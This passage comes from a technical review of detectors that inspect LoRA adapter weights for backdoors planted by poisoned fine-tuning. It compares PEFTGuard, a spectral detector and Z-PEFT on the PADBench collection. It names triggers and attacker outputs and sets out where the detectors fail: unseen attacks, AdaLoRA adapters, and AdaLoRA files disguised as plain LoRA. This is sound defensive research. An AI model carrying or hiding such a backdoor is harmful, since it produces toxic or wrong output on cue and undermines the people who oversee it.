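Replacing the down outputs stopped the attack on all but one prompt, although the gate matrices had changed more. The layers are late in the network, where Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found clean and poisoned adapters easier to separate. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, their separation was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21.

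The largest weight shift need not be the cause of the poisoned behaviour. A weight update ΔW changes a layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. A large change in a direction that triggered inputs never contain therefore has no effect on them, while a small change along the trigger direction has an effect every time the trigger appears. Later layers can also amplify one change in a layer's output and be unaffected by another.

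The larger norms may not reflect a working backdoor. With 5 and 10 poisoned examples, Lelle's attack succeeded on 0% and 1.7% of the test prompts, no better than with a clean adapter. Yet the spread of norms was 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.113 × 10⁻⁴, above all four clean adapters (at most 1.052 × 10⁻⁴). Both values were also above the averages for 15 and 20 poisoned examples, where the attack sometimes worked. The two values each come from a single adapter, so the order may be accidental. But fitting a few injection prompts with the wrong label may be enough to enlarge the update, whether or not the model learns the trigger. Training on the same wrongly labelled prompts without a trigger would test this.

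The patching experiment does not prove that the change in the down matrix is the main cause, either. An MLP block computes

W_down(f(W_gate x) × W_up x),

where f is a fixed function and the two vectors inside are multiplied entry by entry. The output of the down matrix is therefore the output of the whole block. Replacing it also removes whatever the changed gate and up matrices contributed, along with anything that reached the block from changes in earlier layers. Replacing the gate outputs leaves the changed up and down matrices in action. One would expect the down outputs to matter more even if the backdoor sat mainly in the gate. To compare the weight changes themselves, Lelle would have to swap single matrices between the adapters.

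The experiment shows that the MLP blocks in these layers are responsible for much of the attack, at least in the one poisoned adapter Lelle tested. Replacing the value projection's outputs stopped the attack on 8 of the 22 prompts where it had worked, so Lelle goes too far in calling the value projection "causally uninvolved". The starting success rate of 0.733 (22 of 30 prompts) is also puzzling, since the attack had worked on all 60 prompts in the full test. Lelle attributes this partly to the smaller sample, but a drop that large would rarely happen by chance, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

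### Backdoors already in the base model

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) to support the idea that a backdoor dominates the update. That paper studies a different situation, in which the base model already contains a backdoor that survives when the user fine-tunes the model on clean data, and it examines why.

Luong and Chen explain this with a linear classifier. Let σ_base be the largest singular value of the base weights and σ_Δ that of the update. On a triggered input, the base weights push towards the attacker's label with a fraction ρ_bd of their greatest possible strength. The update pushes towards the correct label with at least a fraction ρ_eff of its own, after subtracting whatever the trigger can take away. If the user multiplies the update by s, the correct label wins when

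s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_base / σ_Δ).

The printed assumption is that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd, but the proof works only if it is at most that strong, so the formula is right only if ρ_bd is the exact strength. If the base is 50 times as strong as the update, ρ_bd is 0.4 and ρ_eff is 0.2, the update needs a multiplier above 100. The usual multiplier, α/r, was 1 or 2 in Luong and Chen's experiments.

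Luong and Chen tested base models with two triggers, the rare token "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". After clean LoRA training, the attack still succeeded on 84% to 100% of triggered inputs. Full fine-tuning weakened the attack much more in some cases. For one model on film reviews, the attack success rate was 14% after full fine-tuning and nearly 100% after LoRA, but on a grammar task it stayed at 98% or more even with full fine-tuning. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update by increasing values of s, the success rate stayed high at first and then collapsed, as the formula predicts. At s = 128, the model also lost accuracy on clean inputs.

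None of this shows that poisoned fine-tuning concentrates the update, because these updates came from clean data. It does show that inspecting ΔW can miss a backdoor that was already in the base model. Computing ΔW subtracts the base model's weights, so an adapter's update can look ordinary while the complete model still responds to the trigger.

The same inequality, reversed, describes an adapter that installs a backdoor in a clean base model. The update must overcome the base model's tendency to give the right answer, so in the linear classifier it needs a minimum strength along the trigger direction. In a real network, many layers can each contribute part of the change, so no single matrix has to contain an unusually strong direction. An adapter with 196 matrices can spread the change much more widely than one with four, which fits the opposite results of the two studies.

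## Can a classifier learn to recognise poisoned adapters?

Weight-only detection began with image classifiers, whose last layer has one row of weights for each class. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, expected a backdoor (a "trojan" in much of this literature) to enlarge one of these rows. The attacker labels triggered pictures of every kind as one target class, so the target's row accumulates features from all the classes, while each other row accumulates only those of its own. If the features are never negative, as in most image models, the target row should end up with the highest average. To measure how far it stands out, they computed

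Q = (highest average − second highest) / (highest average − lowest).

They tested this on 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. With a threshold of 0.38, they missed 2% of the models triggered by a small polygon and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text gives 2% missed at a false-positive rate of 9%, but its error table gives 16.3%. Last-layer weights also vary naturally between model designs and datasets, so a large collection of clean and backdoored models helps in setting the threshold, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

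The pattern did not carry over to language models of code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined backdoored versions of nine pretrained models in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*. Some models classified programs as vulnerable or not, and others classified pairs of programs as copies or not. The triggers were a line of code that does nothing and, for the vulnerability task, a renamed variable. Hussain and colleagues plotted the last layer's weights for each class and found no shift in any model. They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the last layer, so that the backdoor had to be in that layer, and still found no major shift. A literature review, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), describes the same result and a related one, in which the attention weights of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models did not differ significantly.

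Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor can spread over more weights because these models are larger, and that code triggers are subtler than photo filters. Size cannot explain the result with frozen weights, because the last layer contained the whole backdoor in that case. A likelier reason is that language models usually pass both positive and negative values to their last layer, and adding up such values need not raise a row's average. The Q statistic would not have helped either, because it always equals 1 when there are only two classes.

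This negative result concerns one pattern in one layer. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) learned the pattern from many models labelled clean or backdoored instead of specifying it in advance. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained model that all the models came from and rescaled each matrix. They then kept the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups and fitted a simple classifier to them. On one set of TrojAI image models, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99, while the average Frobenius norm did no better than chance. On question-answering language models, the classifier reached 0.97, or 0.90 without the subtraction. It generally needed about 50 training models of the same design, and it failed on a set where the test models had different triggers from the training models.

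### The recipe

To train a classifier to recognise poisoned adapters, the defender first fine-tunes hundreds of adapters on one base model, using clean data for some and deliberately poisoned data for the others, so the label of each adapter is certain. The defender then turns every adapter into a list of numbers of the same length, called its features. These can be summary statistics, such as spectral entropy, or the entries of the weight update themselves.

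The defender then fits a classifier. The simplest kind, logistic regression, gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)),

where the z's are the features, and the w's and b are numbers that fitting adjusts until the poisoned adapters get high probabilities and the clean ones low. Suppose there are two features with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −2. An adapter with feature values 2 and 1 has a sum of 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

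The defender chooses the threshold on a small validation set of adapters, then measures accuracy on test adapters that were not used in fitting. Testing on separate adapters is essential because each adapter is a single example, however many weights it has. A classifier with more features than examples can almost always separate its training set perfectly, even with random labels.

A feature also has to refer to the same thing in every adapter. Huster and colleagues had this problem with image models trained from random starting weights, whose internal units come in an arbitrary order. For one model design, the AUROC was 0.44 on the raw weights and 0.90 after they sorted the weights in each matrix by size. Models fine-tuned from a shared base mostly keep the base's order, and sorting slightly reduced accuracy there. In LoRA adapters, the entries of ΔW can be compared from one adapter to another,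 but those of A and B cannot, because many different pairs of A and B give the same product. PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, and the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore both start from the product BA.

### PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters

Sun and colleagues trained 5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored adapters, a collection they call PADBench. The backdoored ones come from seven datasets, always with 5% of the training examples poisoned. Two of the datasets contain images, and the other five contain only text:

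| Training data | Trigger | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" |
| IMDB (film reviews to rate) | four kinds | "positive" |
| AG News (news items to sort) | four kinds | "World" |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca (instructions) | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | toxic text |
| toxic-backdoors-hard (instructions) | a sentence containing "Manchester United" | toxic text |

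The four kinds of trigger for film reviews and news are a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D movie, a particular grammatical structure, and a biblical style. Software rewrites the whole text to add either of the last two.

The collection covers LoRA and four variants. QLoRA trains the adapter on a compressed base model, LoRA+ uses a higher learning rate for B than for A, AdaLoRA adjusts the rank during training, and DoRA treats the size and direction of the weights separately. It also covers seven language models, from the small RoBERTa-base to Llama-2-13B, an image model, and a model for images and text.

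PADBench is less varied than this list suggests. Llama-2-7B is the base for 9,300 of the adapters, and 8,300 come from toxic-backdoors-hard, which uses only one kind of trigger. Most of the adapters have rank 256, while the other studies of LoRA poisoning use ranks of 8 or 16.

The backdoors barely affect ordinary performance. Clean film-review adapters on Llama-2-7B classify 97.0% of reviews correctly, and backdoored ones classify between 96.0% and 97.3% correctly, depending on the trigger. A user who tests an adapter on normal reviews therefore has no reason to suspect it.

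### PEFTGuard

PEFTGuard keeps every entry of the weight updates. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 layers has a query update and a value update of 4,096 by 4,096 entries. Sun and colleagues stack these 64 matrices into one block, like the red, green and blue channels of an image. The block holds 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion. Its size does not depend on the adapter's rank, because the update BA always has the same shape as the base matrix. A classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 reached at least 96% accuracy on ranks from 8 to 2,048.

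An ordinary neural network would need a separate weight for every connection from an entry to its first layer, which is too many for a block of this size. PEFTGuard therefore begins with a convolutional layer, which condenses the block by applying the same small set of weights at every position. Fully connected layers then classify the adapter from the result. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with the maximum over each region, accuracy on one attack fell from 98.3% to 89.3%. With the average over each region, it fell to 50%, perhaps because positive and negative entries cancel.

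For a typical experiment they had 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. They used 360 for fitting, 40 for validation and 100 for testing, and trained the classifier three times. The average accuracies on the test adapters were as follows:

| What varied | Settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and trigger, on Llama-2-7B | 11 | 98.3–100% |
| Adapter method | 5 | 98.0–100% |
| Language model | 7 | 98.3–100% |
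| Which attention matrices the adapter changes | 6 | 100% |
| Image models, with and without text | 2 | 99.3–99.7% |

In each of these settings, the training and test adapters share the base model, dataset, trigger and training procedure, so the classifier only has to recognise adapters of the same kind as those it was trained on. Within one setting, poisoning leaves a consistent difference in the weights, which a classifier can learn to detect from few examples. Accuracy was 97% with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200. When the attack was new, accuracy often fell to about 50%.

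PEFTGuard also classified the AdaLoRA adapters perfectly, although their backdoors worked on only 11.2% of triggered prompts on average. It must be detecting traces of the poisoned data whether or not the model learned the attack well, as Lelle's norms did. That is an advantage for an inspector looking for tampering. But the poisoned examples in this dataset have toxic answers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise training on toxic text, with or without a trigger. Testing it on adapters trained on toxic answers without a trigger would settle the question. Accuracy was still at least 99% on the film reviews, where this objection is weaker because "positive" is also a normal answer.

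Sun and colleagues also compared PEFTGuard with four earlier detectors on sentence triggers. These detectors run the model, and three of them only work for models that choose among a few labels. The figures are the best result for each:

| Detector | What it uses | Film reviews, RoBERTa-base | Instructions, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | generated text that may contain the trigger | 50% | – |
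| AttenTD | unusual attention to candidate trigger words | 50% | – |
| PICCOLO | words reconstructed as likely triggers | 76% | – |
| MNTD | the model's internal response to chosen queries | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | query and value updates | 99% | 100% |

The comparison puts some of the older methods at a disadvantage. T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, and AttenTD tests single words as triggers, whereas the trigger here is a sentence. PEFTGuard was trained on labelled examples of the attack used in the test. MNTD is the closest match to PEFTGuard, since it also trains a classifier on clean and backdoored models. MNTD's scores of 88% on film reviews and 51% on instructions suggest that the weights are better evidence of a backdoor than the model's responses when the output is free text, at least for an attack the defender already has examples of.

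### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues described the first version of the spectral detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, posted in February 2026. It adds up an adapter's query, key, value and output updates and computes five statistics on the sum: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. The researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. On a separate test set, the detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 2%, but one error in 50 is exactly 2%.

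Adding the four updates together is questionable. The matrices do different jobs, so an increase in one can cancel an unrelated decrease in another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the key and value matrices are also smaller than the other two, so the four updates can't be added as printed without some further step.

The worked example in the first version is wrong as well. It describes a poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92, a Frobenius norm of 12.3 and an entropy of 2.1. If 8.5 is 92% of the sum of the singular values, the others add up to only about 0.74, and the norm cannot be much above 8.5. The entropy is also far too high for an update dominated by one direction. The numbers may be only an illustration, but they cannot all have been measured on one matrix.

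The later version computes the five statistics separately for each projection, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 features. It gets the singular values through the QR decomposition described earlier, which replaces each update with a 16 × 16 matrix when the rank is 16. Four of the five statistics follow from these values, but kurtosis depends on the individual entries of BA, so it needs a separate calculation.

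The features have very different scales, so the detector converts each one to the number of standard deviations from its average. Logistic regression then combines them into a score. If the scores of the clean and poisoned validation adapters do not overlap, the detector sets the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if these are 0.40 and 0.80, the threshold is 0.50. If the scores overlap, it chooses the threshold with the largest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of clean adapters flagged.

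Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built the same benchmark for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each family, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the detector and choose its threshold, and another 50 of each to test it. The detector made no errors on any of the three test sets, although 50 clean adapters are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate.

The improvement from 97% to 100% is three fewer errors on the Llama test set, which is weak evidence about which change in the method helped. A better reason to keep the projections separate is that the most informative statistic and the projection in which it works best both differ between model families. Summing the projections would mix an informative one with three weaker ones.

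### Adapters trained at a single layer

The adapters in this benchmark modify only layer 21. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose this layer after comparing adapters trained at different depths. Part of that comparison used the internal activity of running models, which separated clean from backdoored behaviour better in late layers. Rank mattered less. The first version said that a backdoor would be hard to distinguish from noise at rank 32, but later measurements found a separation of 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32.

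In the benchmark, the four matrices that the detector examines contain everything the adapter learned, including the backdoor. An ordinary adapter modifies every layer. In a 28-layer model with adapters on all seven projections, the detector would examine only 4 of 196 matrices, and much of the backdoor could be in the MLP blocks, as Lelle's patching experiment suggests, or in other layers.

Clean adapters would also look different. When training can spread a task over 196 matrices, each matrix probably changes less, and its singular values may have a different pattern. The averages and threshold from single-layer adapters would no longer apply. The detector might flag many clean adapters or miss most of the poisoned ones, and the published results don't show which it would do.

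One remedy is to train a new calibration set of ordinary adapters and compute the five statistics for all 196 matrices. That gives 980 features, nearly twice the number of calibration adapters, so the classifier could easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Averaging each statistic over the matrices would avoid this, but it would also hide a change that affects only a few of them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried such averages in a side analysis of 2,104 adapters from the three model families. The averages depended more on the family than on poisoning, and they found no region where the poisoned adapters of all families cluster. An inspector therefore needs a separate calibration set for each family.

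### What each detector keeps and what it costs

| | PEFTGuard | Spectral detector, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per adapter | about 1.07 billion (Llama-2-7B) | 20 |
| Matrices examined | query and value, every layer | query, key, value and output, one layer |
| Directions of the update | kept | mostly lost |
| Adapters for fitting and validation | 400, half of them poisoned | 500, of which 100 poisoned |
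| Needs retraining for | each new input size | each new model family |

Two updates can have identical singular values but point in different directions, so that one makes the model write toxic text and the other makes it write polite French. The spectral detector can tell them apart only if their kurtosis differs. PEFTGuard uses the full matrices, so it can learn which directions go with a particular attack. This probably makes it better at detecting attacks it has seen before and worse at detecting new ones. The spectral detector is less able to memorise one attack, but it could mistake a harmless update for a poisoned one if the update is unusually concentrated.

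PEFTGuard also takes a much larger input. In standard 32-bit numbers, its block takes up about 4.3 GB for each adapter, while a rank-8 adapter file for the same 64 matrices holds the same information in about 17 MB. The spectral detector needs only four small decompositions and the kurtosis of four matrices, so it is more practical for a repository with thousands of uploads. Neither detector uses the MLP matrices.

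Both detectors require labelled poisoned adapters. The spectral detector uses the 100 poisoned adapters in its calibration set to fit its logistic regression and set its threshold, although the first version of its paper describes it as learning only what clean adapters look like and flagging anything unusual. PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy with 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters for fitting, plus 40 for validation, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a completely new setting still takes substantial time. For each new base model, the defender has to fine-tune at least a hundred or so adapters, and decide which attacks to put into them, before inspecting the first download.

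## Does a trained detector work on attacks it has not seen?

In most tests so far, the detector was trained and tested on poisoned adapters made with the same dataset, trigger and training procedure. Someone who downloads an adapter can't assume such a match. The trigger might be a rare word or a biblical style, the adapter's ordinary task could be anything, and the attacker can pick a combination that nobody has put into a training set.

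A classifier learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. If it learns to detect training on toxic text, as it may with some of the PADBench adapters, it will miss a backdoor that only changes the label of a news item. To check for this, researchers leave one attack out of the detector's training and then test the detector on that attack. A leave-one-out test repeats this for each attack, and researchers can hold out ranks or adapter methods in the same way.

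### PEFTGuard on new attacks

Sun and colleagues ran this test with the four attacks on news items. They trained PEFTGuard on each attack in turn and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 pairs. Accuracy was at least 98% on the attack it was trained on. On new attacks, accuracy was above 65% for only one pair, with 95% when PEFTGuard was trained on the grammatical trigger and tested on the biblical style. For six pairs it was exactly 50%, which a detector would get by giving every adapter the same label.

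The AUROC for the same 12 pairs ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, so the scores separated poisoned from clean adapters better than the accuracies suggest. After training on the fixed sentence, PEFTGuard reached an AUROC of 0.965 on the biblical style but an accuracy of only 64%. It scored most of the poisoned adapters higher than the clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The new attack probably raised the scores, but less than the familiar attack had. An inspector could move the threshold using a few labelled examples of the new attack, but would not have such examples for an unseen attack.

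Sun and colleagues improved the results by training on three attacks together and adding two techniques. Contrastive learning trains the classifier to represent adapters with the same label similarly and adapters with different labels differently. Model fusion averages the weights of several classifiers, here three, trained on the same data. With both techniques, accuracy on the held-out attack was 90% to 95%, and the AUROC was 0.922 to 0.993.

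Contrastive learning and fusion both seem necessary. With the grammatical trigger held out, accuracy was 91% with both, 74% without contrastive learning and 68% without fusion. With only two attacks in the training set, accuracy was 59% at best. Sun and colleagues made these comparisons on the held-out attack, so the results may have influenced which version they chose, and the 91% could be somewhat too high.

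These tests are also easier than they look, because the tests for all four attacks use the same 250 clean news adapters. Holding out an attack changes only the poisoned half of the test, so the clean half still comes from the same dataset and training procedure as the clean adapters the detector was trained on. In a repository, most clean adapters would come from other datasets or training procedures, and the attack tests don't measure how many of them PEFTGuard would flag.

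### Sixteen numbers for each attention head

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) built a detector specifically for unfamiliar adapters, a task they call zero-shot detection. It uses singular values, like the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but computes them from every layer and from much smaller pieces of each matrix.

An attention block divides its work among several heads, which process the text in parallel. Each head has its own slice of the query and value matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, and each slice has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. If B_h contains the rows of B that belong to head h, the update to that head's slice is

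ΔW_h = B_h A.

Pitzalis and colleagues compute its singular values with the same QR shortcut as the spectral detector. They then describe each slice with 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values themselves. The others are:

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Energy | sum of σᵢ² |
| Frobenius norm | square root of the energy |
| Sum | sum of σᵢ |
| Concentration | σ₁ / sum of σᵢ |
| Spectral entropy | H, as defined earlier |
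| Effective rank | e^H |
| Stable rank | energy / σ₁² |
| Kurtosis | that of the singular values, minus 3 |

Effective rank and stable rank both estimate how many directions an update uses. For a flat update with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, both equal 4. For the peaked update with singular values 3.46, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, the effective rank falls only to 3.46, while the stable rank falls to 1.33 because it is calculated relative to the strongest direction.

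Several of the 16 numbers are functions of others. For example, energy is the square of the norm, and effective rank is a function of entropy. These redundant numbers can still help, because logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its features and cannot square them or take exponentials. All 16 depend only on singular values, including the kurtosis, which the spectral detector instead computes from the individual entries of the update. Z-PEFT therefore discards the direction of each change. Pitzalis and colleagues do this deliberately, because it makes it harder for the classifier to memorise one particular trigger.

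They do this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, though the sum has the weakness mentioned earlier, that it combines matrices with different jobs. For Llama-2-7B this gives 3 × 32 layers × 32 heads × 16 = 49,152 numbers per adapter. PEFTGuard uses roughly 21,800 times as many. For 850 training adapters, the features take 164 MiB, compared with about 3.3 TiB for the raw updates.

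Features still far outnumber adapters, so Pitzalis and colleagues penalize large weights in the classifier to make it less likely to fit chance patterns. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, holding out each part of the training adapters in turn to check a classifier fitted on the rest.

A single Z-PEFT detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the kinds of adapter it was trained on. Its training set covered four groups of datasets, six attacks, five adapter methods and ranks from 8 to 2,048.

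### Training on one attack or on three

Pitzalis and colleagues repeated the 12-pair test on news items. Each cell below gives the AUROC of Z-PEFT first and that of PEFTGuard second:

| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on grammar | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | – | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.829 / 0.851 | – | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
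| Grammar | 0.601 / 0.828 | 0.880 / 0.845 | – | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.996 / 0.849 | – |

The average is 0.872 for Z-PEFT and 0.815 for PEFTGuard. The earlier spectral detector averaged 0.479, slightly worse than guessing.

The PEFTGuard figures come from Sun and colleagues. Pitzalis and colleagues reprint them with rows and columns swapped, so their table pairs each Z-PEFT result with the PEFTGuard result for the opposite direction. The table above corrects this. The averages stay the same, and Z-PEFT does better in 8 of the 12 pairs either way.

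With the pairs matched correctly, Z-PEFT's advantage over PEFTGuard comes entirely from training on the rare word or the biblical style, where it does much better. PEFTGuard is ahead on average after training on the fixed sentence or the grammatical trigger. The biblical style and the grammatical trigger both rewrite the whole text, and Z-PEFT trained on either one detects the other well. However, it has difficulty detecting the rare word after training on the grammatical trigger (0.601).

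Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth is closer to what a defender would do. The table includes Sun and colleagues' own results with contrastive learning and fusion, which Pitzalis and colleagues leave out of their comparison:

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard with contrastive learning and fusion | Earlier spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
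| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

For Z-PEFT, training on three attacks works much better on average than training on one. It does no better than picking the best single training attack for each target after seeing the results, which gives an average of 0.945. An inspector can't pick that way, so the steadier result from three attacks is more useful.

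Z-PEFT probably relies on different statistics for different attacks rather than on one universal sign of poisoning. Pitzalis and colleagues worked out how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. Concentration and kurtosis contributed most for the rare-word attack, but the contributions differed for other attacks. The most important groups of features came mainly from the value matrices of layers 20 and 26, though each group contributed little. The differences between attacks may be why training on a mixture of them helps, since the classifier learns to use different statistics from each one.

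### The wrong way round

The results are much worse for some other kinds of unfamiliar adapter. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out one adapter method at a time, Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.992 for LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but 0.263 for AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training.

An AUROC of 0.263 means a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one in only about 26% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector's scores still partly separate the two groups, but in the wrong order, so reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.737.

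PEFTGuard has the same problem in an extreme form. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, it reached at least 99% accuracy on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but its AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.000. Every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one, so reversing the scores would have given a perfect detector. But an inspector would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know this, and could then train on them instead. PEFTGuard's accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50%, which is only possible with fully reversed scores if they all fall on the same side of the threshold, so it gave every AdaLoRA adapter the same label.

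Both groups of researchers suspect that AdaLoRA's changing rank causes the problem. AdaLoRA weakens or removes the less useful directions during training, which may leave even a clean update with a few dominant directions. Poisoning can then make the update less concentrated, although it would make a flatter update more concentrated. This cannot fully explain PEFTGuard's results, because PEFTGuard works on the raw entries of the update. These backdoors also rarely worked, and it is unclear how much that matters. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, Z-PEFT classified them perfectly and relied mostly on stable rank, so clean and poisoned AdaLoRA adapters do differ in a way it can use, but it has to learn that difference from AdaLoRA examples.

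An inspector can often recognise an AdaLoRA file, because it contains a third set of numbers besides A and B, and can send it to a separate detector. But a publisher could multiply these numbers into A or B and release what looks like an ordinary LoRA adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues do the same multiplication before computing their features.

Z-PEFT also did badly on one held-out attack. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a mixture of datasets, attacks, methods and ranks, but left out the adapters from toxic-backdoors-alpaca, the instruction dataset with "SolidGoldMagikarp" as its trigger. Its AUROC on them was 0.635, compared with 1.000 when these adapters were in the training set. The mixture included the other instruction attack, which also makes the model write toxic text but has a sentence containing "Manchester United" as its trigger. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the poor result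 to the difference in attack style.

Another possible explanation is that the clean adapters were unfamiliar too. PADBench has separate clean adapters for each of the two instruction datasets, so leaving out one dataset presumably removes both its clean and its poisoned adapters from training. The same is true of AdaLoRA. Unlike the attack tests on news items, both tests therefore changed the clean adapters as well as the poisoned ones. A new attack alone can lower the score, though, since Z-PEFT reached only 0.601 on the rare-word attack after training on the grammar attack, with the same clean adapters. Testing the familiar instruction attack with these unfamiliar clean adapters would help distinguish the two explanations.

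More varied training data does not always help. Z-PEFT's AUROC on the held-out "Manchester United" attack at rank 256 was 0.9999 after training on the same attack at other ranks, but 0.887 after training on the full mixture. The AdaLoRA adapters in the mixture may be partly responsible, since the classifier has to fit both them and the LoRA adapters with one set of weights.

### Changing the rank

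Changing the rank hurts detection far less than changing the adapter method. Pitzalis and colleagues left each of nine ranks out of training in turn, and Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every rank from 8 to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. Most of these ranks lie between others in the training set, so the detector only has to interpolate. Rank 2,048 is higher than any of the ranks left in training, which may explain why it did worst, but rank 8 is lower than any of them and its result was perfect.

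The division into heads may be part of the reason. A head's slice in Llama-2-7B has 128 rows, so it has at most 128 nonzero singular values, however high the adapter's rank. Raising the rank from 128 to 2,048 therefore doesn't lengthen a head's list of nonzero singular values, but it would make the list for a whole matrix 16 times as long.

A detector can have a high AUROC at every rank and still need a different threshold for each. Lelle's statistic, the spread of norms across matrices, also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32 when Lelle set a new threshold for each rank. But its values grow with rank, so the threshold from rank 16, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, failed at both. At rank 8, all the values were below that threshold, so it caught no poisoned adapters. At rank 32, the lowest value was about 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, so the threshold flagged every clean adapter.

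In these tests, the AUROC compares only adapters of the same rank, so it cannot reveal such a shift. Z-PEFT's accuracies can't either, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in each test. PEFTGuard's high accuracy across ranks is better evidence, because the detector kept its threshold from rank 256.

### How fair is the comparison?

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT performs best among the detectors that use only weights. Whether it outperforms PEFTGuard depends on which version of PEFTGuard is compared. In the leave-one-attack-out test, PEFTGuard had 24 hours to train and completed almost three passes over the data. The raw updates did not fit in the machine's 120 GiB of memory, so the program had to keep loading them from disk.

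PEFTGuard was probably undertrained. For every target, its AUROC after 24 hours of training on three attacks was lower than Sun and colleagues had obtained by training on the best single attack. For the biblical style, it was 0.884 after training on three attacks, including grammar, and 0.986 after training on grammar alone. With contrastive learning and fusion, PEFTGuard's average is 0.963, slightly above Z-PEFT's 0.943. Z-PEFT's advantage in accuracy is therefore unproven, but the small gap doesn't show that PEFTGuard is better, because the two groups ran these experiments separately and may have divided the adapters differently.

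Z-PEFT's advantage in speed is much clearer. It took 31 minutes to train, including feature extraction. Scoring the test adapters took about 14 minutes, compared with 1.2 hours for PEFTGuard. A defender can easily retrain Z-PEFT each time they add new attacks to the training set.

The comparison with the spectral detector is harder to interpret. Pitzalis and colleagues describe the detector as using five features from layer 21, which matches its first version. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' later version uses twenty features, but at most ten of them could be computed here because PADBench supplies only query and value weights for these adapters.

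The five-feature version also failed when trained and tested on the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.45 for the rare word, 0.41 for grammar and 0.64 for the biblical style. It had hardly learned to detect the attacks it was trained on, so its poor results on held-out attacks are not a failure to transfer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed it for rank-16 adapters that change only layer 21 of a smaller model. The PADBench news adapters have rank 256 and change all 32 layers, so most of the backdoor may lie outside the one layer the detector examines.

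These results support examining every layer. They don't show that Z-PEFT works because it divides the matrices into heads, since it also uses more layers and more statistics than the spectral detector. Computing the same 16 numbers on whole query and value matrices in every layer would test whether the division into heads matters.

No test here covers a new base model. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of five models, but the test adapters came from settings that were also in its training set. Every language attack in PADBench uses a trigger and a poison rate of 5%. It is unknown whether either detector would catch a backdoor from 1% poisoned data, or untriggered poisoning like that in the medical models.

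### Since August 2026

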